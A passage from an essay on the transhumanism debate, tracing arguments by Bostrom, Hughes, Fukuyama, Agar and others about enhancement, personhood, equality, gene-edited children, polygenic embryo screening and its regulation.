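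Bostrom replied to Habermas that a child whose parents chose her genes has as much choice over her life as one whose genes came by chance, and perhaps more, since health and talent add more options than they remove. He was comparing the children's options, whereas Habermas was concerned with the child's relation to the people who had designed her. Bostrom accepted that some children might feel oppressed by knowing that their genes had been chosen, but he thought this risk should be weighed against those of an unmodified genome, which can include serious disease.

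Bostrom also accused his opponents of a double standard. If playing Mozart to pregnant women made their children more musical, he argued, nobody would want to ban it because a girl might one day be upset to learn that her parents had "programmed" her gift for the violin before birth. Yet critics of genetic enhancement made similar arguments. He noted that people in the 1970s had also predicted psychological harm to children conceived by in vitro fertilization, and that these predictions proved false.

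The Mozart case is a good reply to Habermas, because the child did not consent to the music and can't undo its effects any more than she could undo a genetic change. It is a weaker reply to Fukuyama's worry about the delayed side effects of germline modification, because music in the womb does not alter anyone's descendants. In vitro fertilization involves no choice of traits, so the happy outcome shows only that people can bear knowing they were conceived in an unusual way.

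Bostrom defended the freedom to make these choices, but he also wrote that it would be "irresponsible" to risk starting a child off with diminished capacities where safe alternatives existed. A parent who distrusted the technology might see little difference between this judgment and the pressure to keep up that Fukuyama had described.

### Hughes and the rights of persons

Hughes agreed with Bostrom that rights do not depend on being human. In *Humanism for Personhood, and against Human-Racism* (2004), he based them on personhood, adopting John Locke's definition of a person as a thinking being that can "consider itself as itself" at different times and places. On this view, any self-aware being has full rights, whatever its species. Great apes, posthumans and machines might qualify, but fetuses and the brain-dead do not. Hughes called the view that rights depend on being human "human-racism".

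Hughes used the idea of personhood to connect disputes that most people kept separate. He thought that women seeking abortions, patients hoping for stem-cell treatments, and Terri Schiavo's husband all had interests that outweighed those of a human being who was not yet, or no longer, a person. Schiavo was a permanently unconscious woman in Florida whom religious conservatives were fighting to keep alive. Bostrom had avoided connecting these disputes, and thought that societies should perhaps decide about fetuses and late-stage Alzheimer's patients separately from the question of posthumans.

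Hughes offered an explanation for the vagueness of Factor X in a long interview with Jamais Cascio, to which *The Next Digital Divide* (Ford, 2005) directed readers. If Fukuyama specified the essential quality, Hughes argued, it would turn out that some humans lack it and that great apes probably have it. Saying what people value about being human would also make regulation easier, because the law could protect that and leave the rest to individual choice. For example, nobody should be free to engineer away rationality and emotional complexity if those are what matter, but if being organic is what matters, "adding lion genes shouldn't be a problem".

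But Hughes's own criterion, self-awareness, drew criticism too. A January review of *Citizen Cyborg* in Betterhumans (2005) accused him of reducing embryos, fetuses and people with profound cognitive disabilities to "property" or "sentient property", with at most a right not to suffer unnecessarily. The reviewer thought that infants would "presumably" have the same status, since they are not self-aware, and that this would permit infanticide. The lawyer Wesley J. Smith repeated the charge the next year, after hearing Hughes speak at Stanford. Smith wrote that a standard of self-awareness would exclude infants and people with profound brain injuries from the moral community, and might lead to killing the brain-injured for their organs.

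Hughes interviewed Smith on his radio program in February 2005, three weeks after the review. In his essays he answered the objection only in part. He accepted that some human beings are not persons and thought this the right result for fetuses and the brain-dead, the examples he gave both in *Humanism for Personhood* and to Cascio. In neither place did he mention newborns, who are the hard case. A week-old baby cannot think of itself as the same being at different times. Hughes could have protected it on other grounds, such as what it will become or how much others care about it, but he had told Cascio that "Rights are for persons, not humans." Bostrom suggested moral agency as the ground of status, which would also exclude the baby, but he offered this as the best version of Fukuyama's view rather than as his own.

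Glenn (2005), in *Review of Citizen Cyborg*, raised a more practical difficulty, that nobody can verify self-awareness from outside. She also objected to the book's statement that anything that is not a citizen is "necessarily property", since the law already recognizes categories in between. She gave Hughes credit for his caution about machines. He had written that machine minds are much less certain to have empathy than enhanced chimpanzees are, and that the duty to recognize self-aware machines must be balanced against the duty to protect existing organic citizens. This caution is sensible, but a strict personhood view leaves no obvious room for it, because if self-awareness is enough for full rights, a self-aware machine has them even without empathy.

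### Democratic transhumanism

*Citizen Cyborg* (Hughes, 2004) described democratic transhumanism as a third way between the "technophobia" of Kass and Fukuyama and others' enthusiasm for enhancement without limits. Hughes meant this politics to reassure people alarmed by transhumanist philosophy.

Hughes wanted enhancements to pass the same safety tests as ordinary medicines. He feared a disaster like thalidomide, the sedative that caused severe birth defects, as much for the harm it would do to the movement as for the victims. He also considered human cloning unethical for the time being because cloned animals had so many defects. But he was willing to tolerate considerable risk. He told Cascio that if a genetic change doubled the lifespan of mice but carried a one percent risk of earlier death, he would make it available and let people decide. Unlike Fukuyama, he did not want a regulator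 that could also reject a safe enhancement on ethical grounds.

Fukuyama and Hughes also disagreed about sex selection. Fukuyama had praised South Korea's restrictions. Hughes thought that similar ones in India and China took choices away from women and left girls to grow up in families that did not want them, all to prevent "largely hypothetical" social harm. The lopsided birth ratios were real, but he was right that their later effects were still only predicted.

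Hughes wanted national health insurance to cover enhancement in order to promote equality. In his essay on democratic transhumanism, he called for universal access to the technologies that would let parents guarantee their children biological capacities equal to those of other children. He did not share Fukuyama's belief in a rough natural equality that technology might upset. *Transhumanism's Vital Center* (Forman, 2005) quotes Hughes's book as saying that "a lot of social inequality is built on a biological foundation", which enhancement could redress.

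Hughes used HIV drugs to show that expensive treatments don't have to stay expensive. Patients in rich countries paid for them for a decade. Then poorer countries threatened to ignore the patents, public health campaigners applied pressure, and the cost fell below a dollar a day. He said nobody would have wanted to ban the drugs until everyone could afford them. Still, he conceded to Cascio that cognitive enhancement is probably a different kind of case, because cleverer people can earn more and buy further enhancement, and a "posthuman" aristocracy might pull away from everyone else. His answer, to spread access quickly, is reasonable, but it needs governments to act before the gap opens, and a dollar a day was still more than many HIV patients in Africa earned.

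### The quarrel with the libertarians

Many of Hughes's fellow transhumanists wanted neither the regulation nor the taxes. Ronald Bailey gave their view in his 2004 reply to Fukuyama in Reason. He argued that the first enhancements would be pills, which almost anyone could have, and that genetic engineering would later give children advantages that others already get by luck. He therefore expected markets to reduce inequality without a program to make them do so. He also denied that political equality had ever rested on biology, since slavery and tyranny flourished when everybody was unenhanced. Those examples show that a shared biology is not enough to produce equality, but equality might still require it.

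Hughes tried to persuade libertarians, from their own premises, that a strong state was necessary. He argued that engineered organisms and tiny self-copying machines could cause catastrophes, and that no insurance policy covers the accidental destruction of the biosphere. The public would accept new technologies only if it trusted somebody to check them. Posthumans would also need the state's protection, because even with superior reflexes they would be "severely outnumbered". Hughes took the danger of an attack on the enhanced more seriously than Bostrom did. He also thought it odd for transhumanists, who want to replace chance with design, to praise the free market because nobody designed it.

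In his 2005 review of *Citizen Cyborg* in *Reason*, Bailey argued that Hughes trusted majorities too much. Germany, Austria and Norway, social democracies of the kind Hughes admired, banned the creation of embryonic stem cell lines, while private research remained legal in the United States. Elected representatives, rather than corporations, had ordered the sterilization of tens of thousands of Americans. Hughes also wanted the United Nations to have powers of taxation and a standing army, though it had just voted for an ambiguous resolution against human cloning. These facts are awkward for Hughes because his program needed voters to pay for technologies that many of them wanted to forbid. However, he did not think voters should decide everything. He told Cascio that control over one's own body and mind was a basic right that should override other people's disgust.

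### How far Hughes differed from Bostrom

By 2007 Bostrom and Hughes no longer differed mainly over money. That year *The Hastings Center Report* printed letters from both men about an essay by the philosopher Nicholas Agar, along with Agar's reply. In *Human vs. Posthuman* (2007), Bostrom argued that people already hold some values that only a posthuman could fully realize. Most people want to avoid cancer and dementia, and avoiding them is still desirable at seventy. If medicine abolished lethal disease and nothing else changed, he wrote, life expectancy would rise to about a thousand years.

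Agar thought it was neither immoral nor irrational to try to become posthuman, but that it was not irrational to decline either. He said Hughes agreed with him and Bostrom did not. This is slightly unfair to Bostrom, whose letter says that many people "may have reasons" to develop posthuman capacities, though Bostrom did think that careful reflection on ordinary human values would support doing so. Hughes said that most transhumanists would be satisfied if each person could find their own values, "human or not".

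Hughes was less permissive about what people might do to their own minds. In his letter, he asked when changing one's brain amounts to selling oneself into slavery. He also thought society could not accept posthumans who had removed all fellow-feeling for ordinary humans. He wrote that the need to keep the capacities for solidarity and egalitarianism would have to limit both transhumanist liberalism and the range of possible posthumans. In *Citizen Cyborg*, he had treated self-awareness as enough for citizenship. He was now adding an emotional requirement, much as Fukuyama had done when he included feeling in Factor X.

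## Where the two sides part, and the evidence since

By 2007 Hughes was worrying about how posthumans would behave as well as what rights they deserved. Fukuyama's argument about equality mixes the same two concerns. Part of it is the claim, which Bostrom broke into three premises, that a shared essence justifies equal rights. The other part is a prediction that people would stop believing in equality if some of them were plainly superior to the rest. Bostrom's premises don't address this prediction, and neither does his example of a visitor from outer space, who would deserve rights even if everyone who met her refused to grant them.

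Fukuyama never separated the claim that equal rights depend on a shared human essence from the claim that they depend on people believing in equality. In 2004 he based equal rights on a shared essence, but he also warned of a threat to "the idea of equality", which sounds like a worry about belief. His 2026 memoir, as quoted in Reason's *The rebirth of history and the last man* (2026), describes equal rights as a form of "universal recognition", which people can withdraw. In July 2025, in *Francis Fukuyama — AGI and the Recommencement of History*, Walker asked him whether liberal democracy would suit a world of creatures with different natural rights. Fukuyama answered that liberalism and democracy both assume human equality, and that this assumption would fail if people accepted that there were "different categories of human beings".

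### Can anyone have more than equal status?

The American philosopher Allen Buchanan took up the claim about justification in a 2009 article. He thought that moral status, unlike wealth, does not increase by degrees. Following Kant, he took a person to be a being who can act on reasons and take part in holding others, and being held, to account. Once a being has that capacity, "how well one reasons practically" makes no difference to its status. A wise judge and a muddled one, for example, have the same right to life. Enhanced persons would therefore have the same moral status as everyone else, and their existence would not make anyone less of a person. *Transhumanism and Moral Equality* (Wilson, 2007) had already rejected Fukuyama's objection on similar grounds.

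Nicholas Agar, who had argued with Bostrom and Hughes in 2007, was not persuaded. In *Why is it possible to enhance moral status*, Agar (2012) pointed out that one threshold does not rule out a higher one. A language school puts students with quite different levels of Spanish in the same intermediate class, but still has an advanced class for those who are good enough. All present human persons might be in one class, with room above them for "post-persons". If persons are already inviolable, it is hard to see what more post-persons could be owed. Agar borrowed an answer from the philosopher Jeff McMahan, who thought that inviolability has degrees. On this view, it might be right to sacrifice a few workers at a nuclear plant to save a town, but wrong to sacrifice a post-person to save the same number of people.

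Buchanan had asked what the threshold for the higher status would be. Agar replied that nobody below it could say, because anyone who really understood the reasoning that qualified a being for that status would qualify too. He proposed deferring to sincere beings of much greater intelligence, as a student defers to a better mathematician. This is the weakest step in his argument, because post-persons would be ruling on their own privileges, whereas a mathematician has nothing to gain from the fact that 0.99 recurring equals 1. Fukuyama had warned about this conflict of interest, which would remain even if the post-persons were sincere.

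Agar concluded that it would be wrong to risk creating post-persons, since their needs would take precedence over everyone else's and nobody has a duty to bring them into existence. Douglas (2013), in *Human enhancement and supra-personal moral status*, also thought Buchanan's reply failed, but offered a different answer to the objection. *Weak transhumanism* notes an argument by J. Gray that radical enhancement might lower a being's moral status rather than raise it.

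This disagreement matters little for most of the enhancements debated in 2004. Even under Agar's theory, differences within the present human range don't change a person's status, and a drug that gave everyone the memory of the best human memorizer would keep them all within that range.

### Would people go on believing in equality?

Fukuyama's prediction needs evidence about how people behave, and he gave Walker some. In the Middle Ages, he said, bad nutrition left poor people shorter and less mentally developed than aristocrats, and the physical differences reinforced the belief that the classes needed different political rights. If biotechnology produced the same result, he expected "a call for different classes of rights".

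Later history gives Fukuyama less support. In *Height, Health and History* (1990), Roderick Floud, Kenneth Wachter and Annabel Gregory found that in the early nineteenth century upper-class English boys were several inches taller than poor boys of the same age. Parliament still began widening the vote in 1832, so belief in equality can spread while the classes look different. But reformers could blame that difference on food and housing, which they could not have done if it had been engineered.

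Bostrom had relied on laws and police to restrain enhanced people. In an essay the President's Council published in 2008, he also relied on their character. He imagined a "Plastic World" whose inhabitants could remake themselves at will, and expected them to choose self-restraint. Charles Rubin, in The New Atlantis' *Commentary on Bostrom* (2008), asked why they would. He argued that a king who spares a defeated enemy usually has some reason outside himself, such as a religious obligation or the thought that he may need mercy tomorrow, and that beings with no external constraints would have no such reasons.

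Rubin also used one of Bostrom's own sources against him. Bostrom had taken the phrase "dignity as a quality" from the Hungarian-born philosopher Aurel Kolnai, who thought it most important to be able to endure what one gets without necessarily coming to like it. Rubin objected that people who could change anything would have nothing to endure. This is a good objection to Plastic World, but it hardly applies to somebody who lives to 120 with a good memory and still can't control the weather or other people, or escape death. Rubin's longer essay in The New Atlantis (2008) predicted that the enhanced would treat the unimproved with "pity and condescension". Fukuyama feared the same thing, but neither could point to an actual case.

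### Neanderthals, dogs and chatbots

In 2002 Fukuyama had described Factor X as a whole whose parts depend on one another. When Walker asked whether he would have denied rights to Neanderthals, he admitted the question "poses a real problem". He would protect them from pain and from having their babies taken away. But if a species never developed mentally beyond the level of a seven-year-old child, he thought there was a strong argument for denying it the full set of human rights, including the vote. He reasoned similarly about his dog, which dreams and, he thought, has the emotions of a child of three or four. He expected people to discover that many animals come close to having parts of Factor X that had seemed uniquely human.

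These answers divide Factor X into parts and attach different rights to different parts. They also bring Fukuyama closer to Buchanan's position, because a minimum mental age for voting is a threshold. An adult who meets the minimum now would still meet it after her neighbors enhanced themselves, but the danger is that they might raise it.

Fukuyama was a little more guarded about machines than he had been in 2002. He called the Turing test, which judges a machine by whether its conversation passes for a human's, "a ridiculous test", and said that chatbots already pass it in many respects. He had "no idea" how anyone would establish that a machine was conscious, and considered the question open. When Walker suggested that a machine might win political rights just by convincing people it was conscious, Fukuyama said "maybe". He had argued a few minutes earlier that equality depends on what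 people accept, which made it hard for him to rule this out.

### The gene-edited children

*Our Posthuman Future* began with three scenarios. People would use drugs to choose their personalities, medicine would keep them alive past a hundred in poor health, and the rich would routinely screen embryos until young people's looks and intelligence revealed their social class.

Drugs have come closest to what Fukuyama described. In US government surveys, parents reported a diagnosis of attention deficit disorder for about 8 percent of children in 2003 and 11 percent in 2022, and around half of the children with a current diagnosis in 2022 were taking medication. Better detection may explain some of the increase. American life expectancy has risen only slightly, from about seventy-seven years in 2002 to seventy-nine in 2024.

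In November 2018, the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the first births after germline modification, twin girls known as Lulu and Nana. He had edited their genomes when they were embryos, using CRISPR, a tool that cuts DNA at a chosen place. A third child, Amy, was born in 2019. He wanted to make the children resistant to HIV by disabling the gene CCR5. Their fathers carried the virus, but clinics could already prevent its transmission by washing the sperm. The edits were therefore meant to give healthy embryos a protection that most people lack, which is nearer to enhancement than therapy.

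The case supports Fukuyama's fear of unforeseen effects better than his fear of a genetic caste. Some Europeans naturally carry a mutation that disables CCR5, but the editing produced different mutations that nobody had studied, and one twin kept an unaltered copy of the gene. He Jiankui has said the children are healthy, but they are still too young to show the late side effects Fukuyama had warned of. Fukuyama told Walker that unanticipated consequences were probably among the most powerful dangers of enhancement. He also expected more gene-edited children, because editing was "such an obvious path" for somebody with money and ambition.

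### Choosing among embryos

Companies now sell a version of Fukuyama's third scenario. They calculate a polygenic score for each embryo, which adds up the small effects of many genetic variants to predict a disease or a trait. In 2025 Orchid charged $2,500 an embryo for screening that focused on disease. Nucleus Genomics charged $5,999 and Herasight up to $50,000, and both offered predictions of intelligence. Customers also need in vitro fertilization, which costs roughly $15,000 to $20,000 a cycle in the United States and accounted for about 2.6 percent of American births in 2023. Few of those births involved selection for intelligence. In October 2024 the *Guardian* reported that one company, Heliospect, had worked with more than a dozen couples.

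Karavani and colleagues (2019), in *Screening Human Embryos for Polygenic Traits Has Limited Utility*, worked out how much such a couple could expect to gain by choosing the highest-scoring embryo over a random one:

gain ≈ c × r × SD/√2

Here *c* is the expected maximum of *n* draws from a standard normal distribution, where *n* is the number of embryos. For five embryos, *c* is 1.16. The predictor's correlation with the trait is *r*, and SD is the trait's standard deviation, which is 15 for IQ. The formula divides by √2 because embryos from the same parents have only about half the population's genetic variance between them.

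If the score explains 5 percent of the variance in IQ (r² = 0.05), *r* is about 0.224 and the gain is 1.16 × 0.224 × 10.6, or about 2.8 points. In 2025 Herasight's researchers reported a correlation of about 0.4 for their predictor, which raises the gain to 4.9 points. With ten embryos, *c* is 1.54 and the gain is 6.5 points, close to the "more than six" that Heliospect had advertised.

Real couples should expect less, because many have fewer than five healthy embryos and the chosen one may not lead to a birth. Herasight was also evaluating a product it sells, and polygenic scores work less well for people without European ancestry. Individual results also vary a lot by chance. If siblings' IQs correlate at about 0.5, a child chosen from five embryos at *r* = 0.4 would still score below an unselected brother or sister more than a third of the time. Karavani and colleagues studied twenty-eight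 large families with adult children, and the child with the highest genetic score for height was the tallest in only seven of them.

A five-point gain is less than half the average difference between two siblings, which is about twelve points on the same assumption. Nobody could pick these children out in a classroom, so one generation of screening would not create the identifiable class that Fukuyama feared, but several generations might. If one class selected its embryos this way for four generations, married only within itself and had predictors that stayed accurate, its advantage could approach twenty points. I would not count on all of those conditions holding, but the calculation does not rule them out.

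Selecting for one trait can change others. Turley and colleagues (2021), in *Problems with Using Polygenic Scores to Select Embryos*, warned that selecting embryos for educational attainment could raise the risk of bipolar disorder. Fukuyama had this kind of link between good and bad traits in mind, though researchers found this one before such selection was in wide use.

### Who should decide

Fukuyama would give the state a say even in how long people live. Asked whether the government has a right to tell its citizens that they have to die, he answered, "Absolutely," according to *The Case for Enhancing People* in The New Atlantis. In 2025 he cited Castro and Franco as leaders who had outlasted their usefulness, though he recognized that a policy of dying on time has no political support.

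In 2006 the philosophers Mike McNamee and Steven Edwards made a slippery slope argument against transhumanism. They objected mainly that the slope was arbitrary, whereas most such arguments predict something horrible at the bottom. Transhumanists, they argued, had no agreed idea of a good life to help them decide which changes to want or where to stop, so each further step needed only somebody who wanted to take it. They found moderate transhumanism less troubling than the strong kind, but thought this objection undermined both.

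The same year, Bostrom and Toby Ord published *The Reversal Test*, which put the burden of proof on opponents of enhancement. They suggested asking anyone who thinks it would be bad to raise average human intelligence whether it would be good to lower it. A person who rejects both changes must explain why the present level is about the best one. Without an explanation, there is reason to suspect a bias toward whatever already exists.

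Fukuyama told Walker that human emotions resulted from hundreds of thousands of years of evolution and had proved a "winning combination" for survival. Bostrom and Ord had anticipated this defense. They argued that evolution favored what worked in ancestral conditions, when food was scarce and a larger brain needed more of it, and that those conditions have changed.

The test raises a bigger problem for his view of lifespan. If society advances because old people die and their opinions die with them, it should advance faster if people died at sixty. Fukuyama does not recommend shorter lives, and he could reply that they would waste experience. But he would then be weighing harms against benefits, and he would have to show that the best lifespan is about eighty years.

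The reversal test does not answer McNamee and Edwards's objection, because it doesn't help decide how far to go once a change looks like an improvement. But their objection doesn't justify prohibition either. A legislature can set a speed limit without a theory of the good life, even though the exact number is arbitrary within a few miles an hour. It could set limits on enhancement in the same way, which is close to what Fukuyama said about regulators drawing lines where the boundaries are blurry.

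### What the law allows

On germline modification, most governments have taken Fukuyama's side. In *Human Germline and Heritable Genome Editing*, Baylis and colleagues (2020) found that seventy-five countries prohibited starting a pregnancy with a genetically modified embryo. Five of these allowed exceptions, and no country expressly permitted the practice. A Chinese court sentenced He Jiankui to three years in prison, and a 2021 change to China's criminal code set a maximum sentence of seven years for serious cases. The United States blocked trials indirectly. Beginning in December 2015, Congress used its annual spending laws to stop the Food and Drug Administration from considering the applications that trials legally require.

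American practice on embryo screening is much closer to what Bostrom wanted. The American College of Medical Genetics and Genomics advised in 2024 against offering polygenic screening to patients, but companies are free to ignore the advice. Britain, whose licensing authority Fukuyama wanted his own country to copy, does not let clinics choose embryos by polygenic scores. In December 2025 the *Guardian* reported that British patients were getting around this by asking for their embryos' raw data and sending it to Herasight. Fukuyama's comparison with laws against murder answers the problem of evasion better for gene editing, which takes a laboratory and a willing doctor, than for a test that needs only a data file.

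In *Cosplaying as the Last Man* (November 2026), Hanania was still arguing with Fukuyama about life extension and genetic engineering. Fukuyama's newer worry is AI. In 2025 he followed his essay *Delegation and Destruction* with a podcast, *Francis Fukuyama on Agentic AI and the Problem of Delegation*, warning that people will hand too much authority to machines. In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom had already turned to the question of how to control machines more capable than people. In *Deep Utopia* (2024) he asked what people would live for if technology solved all their practical problems.
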